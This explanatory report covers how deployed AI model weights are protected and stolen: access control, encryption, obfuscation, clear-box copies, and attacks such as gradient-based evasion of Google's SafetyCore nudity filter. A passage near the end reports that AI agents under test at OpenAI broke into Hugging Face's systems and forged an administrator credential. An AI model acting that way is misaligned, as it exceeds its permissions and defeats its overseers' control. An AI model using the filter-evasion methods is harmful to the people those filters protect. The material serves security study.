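# Access control, encryption and obfuscation of deployed AI models, and their limits after a breach or a memory dump

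## Where a deployed model's weights are, and what counts as a clear-box copy

A deployed AI model is a trained model that people or programs can use, such as a chatbot on a website or a photo classifier in a phone app. Its developer usually wants others to be able to use it without being able to copy it. Access control limits who can reach the model by requiring credentials, such as passwords, keys or tokens. Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the decryption key. Obfuscation rewrites a model, or rearranges it in memory, so that it is harder to understand but still computes the same thing. Each of these can fail against an intruder who obtains a working copy from a breached server or a memory dump, which is a copy of a running machine's memory. How they fail depends on where the intruder found the copy and what form it was in.

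### Weights, structure and inference

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations, arranged in layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers $x$ and computes

$$y = f(Wx + b)$$

where $f$ is a fixed function and $W$ and $b$ are tables of numbers that training has adjusted. Those numbers are the weights. The model's structure, or architecture, is the plan that fixes how many layers there are, how large they are and which calculation follows which. Inference means running the finished network on an input. It leaves the weights unchanged, but it uses them constantly: a language model goes back to them for every fragment of text it produces.

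Most of the cost of a model is in producing its weights. In a study of how to secure them, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, against an estimated half a cent or less to produce a thousand tokens (word fragments) with a finished model. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its structure, which might be inferred from how the weights are arranged. Research know-how is harder to steal in full. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes it as scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, whereas weights form a single digital artifact. Weights are therefore easier to guard than know-how, but a thief needs to copy them only once.

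Encryption scrambles data using a key, a short secret string of bits. Anyone with the key can recover the original, and with a sound modern cipher nobody else can do so in practice. Many gigabytes of encrypted weights are therefore only as safe as the few dozen bytes of the key. Plaintext weights are weights that a program can read and compute with directly, without a key.

### From training storage to accelerator memory

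A language model with eight billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on one graphics processor (GPU). The largest models take up terabytes, and providers spread them over many GPUs, but the weights follow the same route.

The weights start as a file in the storage of the cluster that trained them. The storage system may encrypt its disks, but it decrypts the file for any person or program that presents a valid credential, including a stolen one. RAND lists extra, less well guarded copies of sensitive data as a separate attack route. Deployment creates more copies. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a proposal for scrambling the layout of weights in memory, contrasts training, where the weights keep changing inside a few closely managed clusters, with serving, where operators copy a finished version to many machines and leave it there.

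Next the file crosses a network to the server that will run it. If the connection is encrypted, as it normally should be, someone tapping the line gets only ciphertext, but the machines at both ends hold the plaintext. The file may also be encrypted on the server's disk. This protects it if someone steals the drive, but not from a program on the running server that has permission to read the file, because the operating system decrypts it for any such program.

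The serving program then loads the weights into main memory. From then on they are ordinarily plaintext, so both the program and the machine's administrator can read them. If the server is a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a physical one), whoever controls the physical machine can normally read them too.

The last step moves the weights over an internal link, usually PCIe, into accelerator memory, which is the memory on the GPU or similar chip that does the arithmetic. Jain and colleagues describe this transfer as unencrypted by default. It happens once, when the service starts, and the weights then stay there in plaintext, unmodified, for as long as the service runs, which may be millions of requests. Common serving software also stores them in large unbroken blocks, in a predictable order. Jain and colleagues argue that this layout lets an attacker who captures only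 raw bytes, with no record of where each layer is, work out the layers and their values.

Who can read the weights changes as they move through deployment. Early on, a credential is enough, and many people and programs may have one. By the end, an attacker needs some control over the machine itself or the hardware around it, but the weights are no longer encrypted.

### Who owns the machine

When a provider runs a model on its own servers, outsiders can use it only through an interface. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains that this lets the developer restrict inputs, monitor use, shut out users who break the rules, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. Anyone who wants the weights has to break in or already work for the provider. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, though they disagreed about much else.

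On rented hardware, the model's owner runs the virtual machine and the serving software, while the cloud operator owns the physical server, the links inside it and the network around it. Jain and colleagues point out that the model's owner can neither audit nor control the operator's hardware and network. The owner also cannot choose which other customers share them. Jain and colleagues describe attack routes from another customer's virtual machine on the same network and from another customer's GPU on the same high-speed interconnect.

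When a model runs on a phone, the phone's owner may be the attacker. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI models on mobile devices, describes how apps ship their models as files in a few recognisable formats, with structure and weights packed together. An attacker can install the app on their own phone and take it apart without breaking into anyone else's device. Huang and colleagues rate attacks on the running model as practical in that setting, and as much harder when the phone belongs to someone else.

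Weights are also easier to reach on small devices. Many have unified memory, a single pool that the main processor and the accelerator share, so an attacker does not have to reach separate accelerator memory. *Tessera* (2026), which proposes decrypting weights only inside the accelerator chip, reports recovering every weight of three small image and language networks from the memory of an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded computer board, without exploiting any software flaw. It adds that edge devices, unlike data centres, are open to physical tampering.

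Models whose developers publish the weights fall outside the problem, because there is no point in guarding particular copies of something anyone can download. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes the computer scientist Justin Cappos likening such models to a helper "you just get to take home".

### Clear-box copies and closed-box access

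A clear-box copy is a copy of a model whose weights and structure the holder can read, run and change. Someone with closed-box access can send inputs to a model and see its outputs, but cannot see its weights. Most papers call these "white-box" and "black-box" access, though not always in the same sense. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the American standards institute NIST (2025) uses "white-box" only for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and "gray-box" for one who has stolen the weights and structure but not the data. Such a thief still holds a clear-box copy, because reading, running and changing a model do not require its training data.

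Shevlane distinguishes between a model as information, a file that people can inspect and pass on, and a model as a tool. Closed-box access lets people use the tool without giving them the file. The provider can revoke that access, but nobody can recall a file once it has been shared. A server breach can take an attacker from closed-box access to possession of the file in a single step. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Post-breach Recovery* that defences built for attackers who can only send queries then "fail by design".

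Several kinds of theft do not give the thief a clear-box copy. The most common may be theft of query access. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting, describes underground markets that sell access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97 per cent. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the account. Buyers would not need that promise if they had the weights, because the provider could not cut off their access.

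Distillation is training a second model on the answers of a first. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), American security agencies say that six China-based firms did this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The distiller ends up with a clear-box copy of their own model. It may behave like the original over a wide range of questions, but its weights are different, and the distiller must pay for the training. Encrypting the original's weights doesn't prevent distillation, because the distiller never accesses them.

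Partial copies are harder to judge because their usefulness depends on which part is missing. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reports that the American start-up Fireworks AI confirmed in November 2026 that intruders had accessed incomplete model weights belonging to some of its customers. If whole layers are missing, the copy will not run properly. If only the supporting software is missing, its absence may hardly matter. Shevlane recalls that Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, and that users could find substitutes online. An encrypted copy is less useful than either kind of partial copy as long as its key stays secret.

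### Two hard cases

Suppose an app package contains both an encrypted model file and its key. Someone who obtains the whole package should count as holding a clear-box copy, even before decrypting the model, because everything needed to do so is within their reach. The encrypted file alone, perhaps from a stray backup, would be unusable. Hiding the key better gives limited protection on a device the attacker owns, since the app must decrypt the model to run it. Huang and colleagues describe several tools that copy the model from memory once it has been decrypted.

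Compiling a model translates the network into machine instructions for a particular chip, leaving no tidy list of layers and weights. If the holder can run the compiled model but nobody can make sense of it, it isn't a clear-box copy, because the definition also requires that the holder can read and change the model. It isn't closed-box access either, because no provider can log or refuse the holder's queries. The developer has lost control over how the model is used, but the model's internals remain protected.

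Models that no one can read with present tools and effort may become readable later. Huang and colleagues cite REDLC, a system that analysed compiled models, recovered their calculations and regenerated versions that could be trained again. They also discuss REOM, a tool that converts phone models built only for inference back into a form that supports training methods. But they distinguish between reaching a model and recovering it, because unusual encryption or custom software can leave an attacker with the file but without a complete, reusable model.

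### Five attacker positions

What an attacker can copy depends on where they stand. Five positions cover most of the published cases.

1. A user with queries only. The firms accused of distilling Claude and GPT worked from the models' answers.
2. The holder of a stolen credential. The buyers on LB.ua's underground markets are an example, with credentials that open the query interface. A credential for the storage system would be far worse, since it could yield the weights file outright.
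3. Code on the serving machine. The nearest recent case is again Fireworks AI. By 林's account the company first noticed misuse of internal credentials on 6 October, and on 24 October intruders got into a development machine and ran their own workloads there. That was a development machine, not necessarily one serving customers, but the position is the same in kind.
4. The administrator of that machine, who can read any program's memory unless special hardware prevents it. A phone owner who has taken full control of the operating system is in this position, and so is an intruder who has gained an administrator's rights on a server.
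5. A person with physical access. Jain and colleagues describe an earlier attack, Hermes, in which a device inserted on the link between main memory and GPU reconstructs a network from the passing traffic.

The list is only roughly in order of increasing power. A thief with the right storage credential may get the whole model without running any code on a server, while a burglar with an encrypted drive may get nothing. Neighbours on rented hardware are hard to place in it. They have no rights on the victim's machine, but according to Jain and colleagues they can obtain raw memory contents from outside the serving software. They are therefore closest to the fifth position in what they can read, even if they never enter the building.

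### What counts as system-level protection

System-level protection means a safeguard that software, hardware or procedure places around a model. Examples include logins, network limits, encryption, filters on inputs and outputs, and trusted execution environments, which are processor modes that isolate code and data from the rest of the machine. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank the field's needs, and hardware isolation of this kind came fourth in importance. A language model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests does not count as system-level protection because it is part of the weights. A thief who takes the weights takes that tendency too, and may then remove it by retraining.

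*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) separates system-level from model-level defences by whether they modify the weights. Obfuscation is a borderline case because some methods alter the stored weights. It counts as a system-level protection here because it is not trained into the model and does not change the function the model computes. Unlike a login, which stays on the server when the weights are stolen, obfuscation of a model file goes with the stolen copy, as encryption does, and keeps working until the holder undoes it.

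## What the holder of a clear-box copy can do

A person who runs a copy of a model on their own machine bypasses the accounts, query limits, logs and filters that guard the hosted version. They can try a million inputs overnight without the provider knowing, read the model's intermediate results, and change its weights.

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes such as "harmless" and "explicit". Shan and colleagues argue that once a classifier leaks, its owner can no longer trust its answers, because the holder of the copy can compute inputs that fool it and no practical defence reliably prevents this. Whether they are right depends on how the holder finds such inputs and what other conditions must be met before the inputs do any harm.

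### Gradients and adversarial examples

Many classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. The gradient of the score is a list with one entry for each number in the input. Each entry gives the rate at which the score rises if that number goes up slightly and the others stay put:

$$\nabla_x s = \left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_n}\right)$$

Developers train a model by using gradients, which measure how its error changes with each weight, to adjust the weights and reduce the error. An attacker with the finished model can use gradients to adjust the input instead, making the error larger. The result is an adversarial example, an input altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets it wrong.

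Take a classifier small enough to attack by hand, with weights (2, -1, 0.5):

$$s(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3$$

Suppose the copied model is a classifier that multiplies three input values by the weights 2, -1 and 0.5 and adds the results to get a score. It labels an input "explicit" if the score is above zero and "harmless" otherwise. The input (0.2, 0.5, 0.4) scores 0.4 - 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.1, so the model labels it "explicit". Because the score is a weighted sum, its gradient is the list of weights, which the attacker can read from the copy without sending any queries. To lower the score, the attacker moves each value by 0.05 against the sign of its weight, which gives (0.15, 0.55, 0.35). The new score is 0.3 - 0.55 + 0.175 = -0.075, which changes the label to "harmless".

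The score fell by 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.175. A step of size $\varepsilon$ moves a score of this kind by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, so an input with more numbers usually needs a smaller step to move the score by the same amount. A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers. If the weights averaged 0.01 in size, changing every number by 0.001 would shift the score by about 1.5.

The gradient of a real network changes as the input moves. Attackers therefore take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. A standard method, projected gradient descent, repeats the step

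$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(F(x_t), y))\big)$$

where $F$ is the model, $y$ is the correct class, $\ell$ is the loss (a measure of how wrong the answer is) and $\eta$ is the step size. The function $\Pi$ trims the total change to a fixed limit. Anyone with the weights can get the exact gradient for every input number at once, by working backwards through the layers.

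Developers can include adversarial examples in training to make a model more resistant, but Shan and colleagues describe this as resource-intensive, only partly effective and bad for accuracy on ordinary inputs. Other methods are mathematically guaranteed to work, but only against very small changes to the input, and they do not scale to large networks. Most of the remaining defences failed once someone designed an attack specifically for them. Shan and colleagues cite one paper that broke 13 of them, each with its own attack.

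### Estimating the gradient from outside

A closed-box attacker has to estimate the gradient. If the service returns its score, the attacker can change one number in the input, send it again and measure how much the score changes. For the three-number classifier this takes four queries, one for the starting point and one for each number, and the returned scores also reveal the weights.

Estimating a gradient from queries takes many more queries when the input is larger. *Prior Convictions* (2018) puts the number at 268,204 for a single gradient of Inception v3, an image classifier whose inputs contain 268,203 numbers, and the attack needs a new gradient at every step. *ZOO* (2017), which introduced an early attack of this type, notes that even one step on a large image can be very slow.

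Researchers soon found ways to estimate the gradient with fewer queries. According to *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019), the ZOO attack uses two queries for each number in the input at every step, over hundreds or thousands of steps. A later method, AutoZOOM, tests random directions instead and uses two queries per step in total, without losing much accuracy. A thousand steps would still require thousands of similar queries, which the provider could notice or refuse.

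The attacker can also train a similar model, compute adversarial examples on it, and hope they carry over to the real one. This avoids most of the queries, but the results depend on how similar the two models are.

### From look-alikes to exact copies

Researchers had plenty of models from phone apps to practise on, but at first they could not easily compute gradients on them, because apps usually ship models in inference-only formats. TensorFlow Lite, the most popular of these formats, had no supported way to convert a model back to a trainable version.

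Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, got around this by computing the attack on similar models. (Yujin Huang also led the 2026 survey of phone models.) App developers often fine-tune a public model, retraining part of it for their own task. Huang and Chen compared an app's model with public models, layer by layer, to find the one it came from. They then fine-tuned that public model to tell a chosen class from the class the app most often confused with it, and computed adversarial images on the result.

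Researchers searched 63,112 Android apps, found 53 that used fine-tuned models, and made 38 of them misclassify altered inputs. A skin cancer app misclassified 47 of 50 altered images, and a traffic sign app misclassified 38 of 50. Attacks on the others failed because some apps lacked the file that names the classes, and because rare tasks such as recognising prostate cancer had too little data to train a good look-alike model.

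Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, built REOM, a conversion tool that replaces or removes the operations that stop an inference-only model from computing gradients. This removed the need for a look-alike model. Of the 244 models they extracted from Android apps, existing converters handled 16 and REOM handled 226, or 92.6 per cent. The other 18 used customised or outdated operations for which REOM found no close equivalent. On nine image classifiers, conversion changed accuracy by at most 1.36 percentage points.

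Zhou and colleagues then compared attacks computed on the converted copy with attacks computed on a look-alike. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified images that each attack turned into errors, for three of the nine classifiers.

| Classifier | Size of change allowed | Converted copy | Look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| General objects | 0.01 | 89.03 | 4.56 |
| General objects | 1.0 | 99.65 | 10.23 |
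| Skin cancer | 0.01 | 1.91 | 0 |
| Skin cancer | 0.1 | 20.58 | 0.31 |
| Skin cancer | 1.0 | 100 | 3.02 |
| Sign language | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Sign language | 0.1 | 31.05 | 2.74 |
| Sign language | 1.0 | 100 | 12.42 |

In the headline result, the copy raised the success rate from 10 to 89 per cent with a hundredth of the change. This was on the general-object classifier, the easiest of the nine to fool with small changes. But an exact copy had the advantage on all nine. At the largest change, attacks computed on the copy succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time, against 2 to 41 per cent for attacks computed on look-alikes.

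*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers from 2019 to 2025. About a third of the attack papers dealt with adversarial examples, but none of the defence papers addressed them.

### SafetyCore

Researchers have since used REOM on a model from SafetyCore, an Android system service that Google introduced in November 2024. The model runs on the phone and checks pictures received in Google Messages for nudity. If it finds any, the app blurs the picture and shows a warning. Kaspersky's *Google forcing Android System SafetyCore on users to scan for nudes* explains that the picture stays on the phone and that the recipient can remove the blur by tapping it and confirming.

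Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), of the French company Skyld AI, set out to extract and fool this model in *Breaking SafetyCore*. They found it unencrypted, in TensorFlow Lite format, among the files that the service had downloaded, and did not have to run the service to get it.

The file needed some work before they could attack it. Besides being inference-only, the model was quantised, meaning that its weights had been rounded to 8-bit whole numbers to save space. The model needs the scale $s$ and offset $z$ of that rounding in order to run, so anyone who has the file can approximately reverse it:

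$$w \approx s\,(w_q - z)$$

where $w_q$ is the rounded weight. REOM did this and produced a version that could compute gradients. Guyomard and colleagues saw no significant difference between the rebuilt model and the original.

They also had to work out what the model's outputs meant. The model takes a small colour image and returns four numbers. Some of these numbers exceeded 0.5 for explicit pictures, but none did for harmless ones. From this and the model's structure, they inferred roughly how Google had trained it, which was enough to choose a loss function.

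They then altered three harmless pictures with projected gradient descent, and the extracted model classified all three as explicit. When they sent the altered pictures to an Android phone, Google Messages blurred all three.

For ethical reasons, Guyomard and colleagues did not show an explicit picture arriving unblurred, although they say the same method produces this result. That would be more harmful than a needless blur, which the recipient can remove with a tap or two. They give no success rate, and they name only one phone model and one version of the service. They claim that an attacker could bypass the filter completely, on any picture, because all Android devices share the same AI model. This is plausible, but the three blurred pictures they published are not enough to establish it.

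### Changing, reusing and selling the copy

The holder of a copy can also use gradients on the weights to retrain the model, for instance to remove a language model's trained refusals. Huang and colleagues describe BARWM, which rebuilds a phone model in trainable form and adds a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model give an answer the attacker has chosen. They also describe TYPHON, which rewrites selected weights without any training and leaves the model's ordinary answers largely unchanged. The hard part of TYPHON is finding which of the many weights matter. To harm other users with either method, an attacker would also have to get the altered model onto those users' phones.

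A holder who only wants a working model can simply reuse the copy. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that DeMistify, an automated tool, could reuse models from 1,250 of 1,511 apps. Extracting one model may also expose many apps. For *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), a study of model theft from Android apps, researchers took 18 distinct models from memory after the apps had decrypted them, and these extractions affected 347 apps.

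The holder can easily resell the copy, and the provider cannot disable it as it could a stolen account. But the seller cannot stop the first buyer from reselling it, so the price may fall quickly.

The copy may also reveal something about its training data. In model inversion, an attacker searches for an input that produces a particular output, hoping it will resemble the training examples. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data, often by checking whether the model is unusually confident about it. Both can work through queries alone, but gradients and unlimited private attempts make them easier.

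Guyomard and colleagues tried model inversion on SafetyCore, but the search quickly collapsed. They suggest this happened because the pictures in each class were too varied to share a typical appearance, and because the classes overlapped. In this case, having the weights was not enough to recover the training pictures. The result is weak evidence about large language models, which can memorise and repeat passages of text.

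### Why a copy is not always enough

Huang and colleagues point out that recovering a model is not enough to exploit it against a working system. Someone with a complete, working copy of an app's model still does not control the input the app receives on another person's phone. This gap is in addition to the one between reaching a model and recovering it.

The main obstacle to using adversarial examples is often getting the altered input to the model. The user of a skin cancer app takes the photograph with their own camera, so an attacker who wants to hide a melanoma would have to alter the picture between the camera and the model, or tamper with the app itself. Huang and colleagues consider such attacks impractical and detectable once the app is on the user's phone. SafetyCore is more exposed because the sender chooses the picture.

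Email filters are exposed in the same way. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied Magika, a small model that Gmail used to identify the type of an attachment and send it to the right malware scanner. Google had published the weights that Gmail was running, so anyone could have a clear-box copy without stealing it. Nasr and colleagues could mislead Magika in 90 per cent of cases by changing just 13 bytes of a file, without breaking the file.

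To get malware through Gmail, the researchers also had to work around its file name checks and its older methods of identifying files. They delivered a malicious PDF to their own account, but because of the disguise, some recipients' computers might not have been able to open it. They also point out that, even after more than ten years of research, very few real attackers are known to have used gradients against a working product. The usual explanation is that attackers have easier ways to get what they want.

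Lacking the software around a model can also be an obstacle. An app prepares each input for the model and interprets the numbers it outputs. *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a tool that had to rebuild this code along with the model before anyone could test the two together on a computer. A language model likewise needs its tokenizer, which splits text into fragments and numbers them. A thief who copies only the weights must find or rebuild this software, which delays a skilled attacker and may stop an unskilled one.

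A copy also becomes less useful when the deployed model changes. Nasr and colleagues tested attacks on a production model that had the same design as the public one but came from a separate training run. With ten bytes changed, attacks prepared on one model fooled the other 35 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent when the attacker had the exact weights. Attackers could recover much of the difference by training several models of their own. Google then deployed a stronger defence that the researchers had developed, and even a well-resourced attacker needed to change 50 bytes to succeed against it 20 per cent of the time. Guyomard and colleagues likewise warn that adversarial pictures made for one version of SafetyCore may not work on the next.

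Replacing the live model protects only the service that uses it. A stolen language model remains as capable as it was when it was taken. It may lose commercial value as better models appear, but someone who wants it for a harmful task it can already do does not need a newer one.

The holder of a copy needs hardware to run it. A model from a phone app will run on an ordinary laptop. A language model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so a thief using GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory would need 25 of them just to hold it. Rounding each weight to four bits would cut that to seven, probably with some loss of quality. Fine-tuning usually needs more memory than running the model, because the computer has to keep intermediate results to calculate gradients. A government or a large company could easily get this hardware. An individual would probably have to rent it,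 and so load stolen weights onto machines that someone else controls.

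## Access control: what credentials protect and what a breach bypasses

Access control is the first obstacle to stealing a model file from a provider's servers. Authentication establishes who is making a request, usually by checking a credential. Authorisation determines whether that person or program may carry out the requested action. An engineer who logs in with the right password has passed authentication, but she still needs authorisation to download the weights of an unreleased model, and in most cases she should not have it.

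Least privilege is the rule that people and programs should have only the permissions their work requires. A program that counts customers' questions needs to read a usage log but not the weights. If an intruder steals that program's credential, least privilege limits them to the log.

### Where the check happens

When a serving machine needs the weights of a new model, it sends the storage system a request with a credential attached. The storage system verifies the credential, looks up its permissions, logs the request and sends the file. After that, the storage system no longer controls the copy, and the serving machine's operating system determines which programs can read it.

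Access control therefore restricts only the requests that pass through the system doing the checking. An attacker can get past it by presenting a valid credential, which the system is designed to accept, or by reading the data through a path that the system does not check. Even if passwords are made longer, a program that controls the serving machine can copy the weights from its memory, and a burglar can pull an unencrypted drive out of a rack.

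When someone uses a stolen credential, the storage log records the access under the credential owner's name, but it records nothing if someone copies the weights from memory.

### Credentials that let a thief use a model

Most of the well-documented credential leaks at AI companies let outsiders use a model but did not expose its weights. In 2025, an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI put a private API key in a public GitHub repository. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025), the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained language models, some of which appeared to have been trained on data from SpaceX or Tesla.

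GitGuardian, a company that searches for exposed credentials, alerted the employee on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The repository was deleted a few hours later. This stopped new people from finding the key there, but only revoking the key would have stopped anyone who had already copied it.

Anyone with the key could query the models under the employee's identity. They could have searched the answers for confidential training data, or collected enough answers to train a model to imitate them. As far as GitGuardian's findings show, the key did not allow anyone to download the weights.

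The Mythos case concerned who was authorised to use a model. Anthropic made Claude Mythos available only to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that a few members of a private Discord chat, one of whom worked for a contractor, had gained access to it on the day it was announced.

Besides using the contractor's access, the group guessed the model's online location from the way Anthropic had named earlier models, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. They had learned how Anthropic named its models from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI systems. A security executive quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*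 said the users reportedly got in "by just changing a model name".

If these accounts are right, the system accepted a valid login without checking whether it covered Mythos, so anyone with such a login could gain access if they knew an obscure name. Names are poor secrets because they appear in documents, logs and other companies' files, and an organisation cannot easily change them all after a leak.

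According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that its core systems were affected. The group could use Mythos but, on this evidence, did not have a copy of it. To avoid Anthropic's notice, they gave it dull jobs such as building websites and avoided asking about cybersecurity, so filters for dangerous requests would have had little to flag.

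Stolen credentials also supply underground markets in model access. Investigators call this LLMjacking, and the company whose credential was stolen gets the bill. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, quotes investigators at Google and its subsidiary Mandiant who saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day. At some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off access.

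### Credentials that open the files

Exposing a credential for a storage system can be much worse. In 2023 the security company Lasso Security searched public pages for access tokens to Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share models. TechRadar's *Millions of Meta LLama AI platform users could be at risk* reports that Lasso's researchers found at least 1,500 working tokens, which gave access to more than 700 business accounts and over 10,000 private models.

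Of those tokens, 655 also allowed changes to files. Their holders could have replaced a model with an altered one, which anyone downloading it afterwards would have received. Least privilege would have helped, because a program that only downloads a model does not need permission to overwrite it.

The most relevant recent case is the breach at Fireworks AI, which trains and runs models for other companies. Its public account of the breach changed over a month. According to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, the company noticed misuse of its internal credentials on 6 October 2026 and published its first bulletin on 9 October. At that point Fireworks knew only that the intruder had read secrets, such as keys and passwords, that some customers had stored for automated tests of their models.

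TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* compares Fireworks' bulletin before and after an update. Fireworks first said it had found no evidence of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. In the update of 9 November, it acknowledged "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts.

By then Fireworks had also suffered the intrusion into its development machines. Greig reports that it began on 23 October, when criminals attacked an outside cloud provider hosting the company's research machines, and reached Fireworks the next day. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg article, dates the whole episode to 24 October. Greig quotes the bulletin directly, so his dates are probably more reliable.

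The press accounts also differ over which intrusion exposed the models. Bloomberg ties the incomplete models to the credential theft of early October, while 杨 lists them among the data exposed across both intrusions. The Fireworks wording quoted by TechRadar fits Bloomberg's account better, because it describes the models' exposure as a later discovery about the incident reported in the company's first bulletin. But Greig reports that intruders reached "other AI-related data", so the October 24 intrusion could have exposed models too.

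"Incomplete models" could mean two things. 林 translates the phrase into Chinese as "incomplete weights", and 杨 as "unfinished weights". Incomplete weights may have layers missing, but an unfinished model may be a checkpoint, a snapshot that training software saves partway through training. A checkpoint normally contains every layer, and it runs, though less well than the final version would. Fireworks offers training as well as hosting, so it would not be surprising to find unfinished models in customers' accounts.

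These reports establish that intruders reached some customers' model files, but not that anyone took a working model. Fireworks described the breaches as part of the LLMjacking wave. If that is right, the intruders mainly wanted tokens they could resell.

The attackers also got in differently each time. In early October, they had credentials that Fireworks' systems accepted. Later that month, they came in through the company that ran some of Fireworks' machines. No matter how carefully Fireworks set permissions on its own platform, it also depended on the security of that company's systems, which it did not control.

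### Credentials that open other credentials

Companies that work together hold keys to one another's systems, so a theft at one can lead to thefts at others. Cursor, which makes software for writing code with AI, had given Fireworks a key to a shared storage area. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* describes what happened after Fireworks exposed the key.

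The key allowed only reading, but the storage area held records of old coding sessions, and some of those records contained other people's credentials in readable form. The attackers used these credentials to get into more Cursor tools. On 29 October they used another stolen credential to put a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users received it.

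Cursor's permissions stopped the attackers from changing anything in the storage area but did not limit what someone could learn from reading it. To judge how dangerous a credential is, a company has to look at the data it gives access to, including any other credentials that data contains.

Credentials can also spread further while a company investigates a theft. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face analysed the attack on its own machines, using a model whose weights are public. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, from leaving its systems.

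Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes tests in which agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud and reached credentials for several internal systems. In a separate test the same day, another model found signing-key material left over from earlier agent activity. A signing key is a secret that a system uses to mark credentials as genuine. The model used the material to create a new administrator credential, so it didn't need to steal one.

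### What revocation can and cannot undo

Revoking a credential means telling the system that checks it to stop accepting it. This works well when the credential only lets its holder use a model. If xAI had revoked its leaked key on 2 March, anyone holding it would have lost access to all 60 models at once, keeping only the answers they had already collected.

Revocation has to cover everything the attacker has obtained. Cursor detected the unusual activity and revoked the key that Fireworks had exposed, according to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, but by then the attackers held the credential for publishing to its marketplace. If they had held a signing key instead, Cursor would have had to replace that key too and reissue the legitimate credentials that depended on it. Otherwise the attackers could have made a new credential each time Cursor revoked one.

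Access controls no longer protect a file once a thief has copied it, because the thief's computer can read the copy without going through the provider's storage system. After the Fireworks breaches, the software company Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted the data it had stored there. This protected the data from later intruders but could not remove any copies that someone had already taken.

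If a single credential grants access to both a model's query interface and its weights, someone who steals it may be able to copy the weights within an afternoon, before anyone revokes it. Using separate credentials for the two is one of the easier precautions a provider can take.

### RAND's attacks and security levels

Stolen credentials are only one way to reach a model's weights. The 2024 RAND study on securing them lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to steal a model. Some use existing credentials, while others undermine the access control system or avoid it. The list also includes physical break-ins, tampering with suppliers' products, and bribing or threatening employees.

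RAND then defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker that the system should probably stop | RAND's rough picture of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
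| 4 | Leading state cyber agency on a standard operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A single weak point can lower the security level of the whole system. A company might encrypt every disk and still fall short of level 3 if one engineer, acting alone and unobserved, can download the weights, because level 3 requires protection against insiders. RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would take years and require help from governments.

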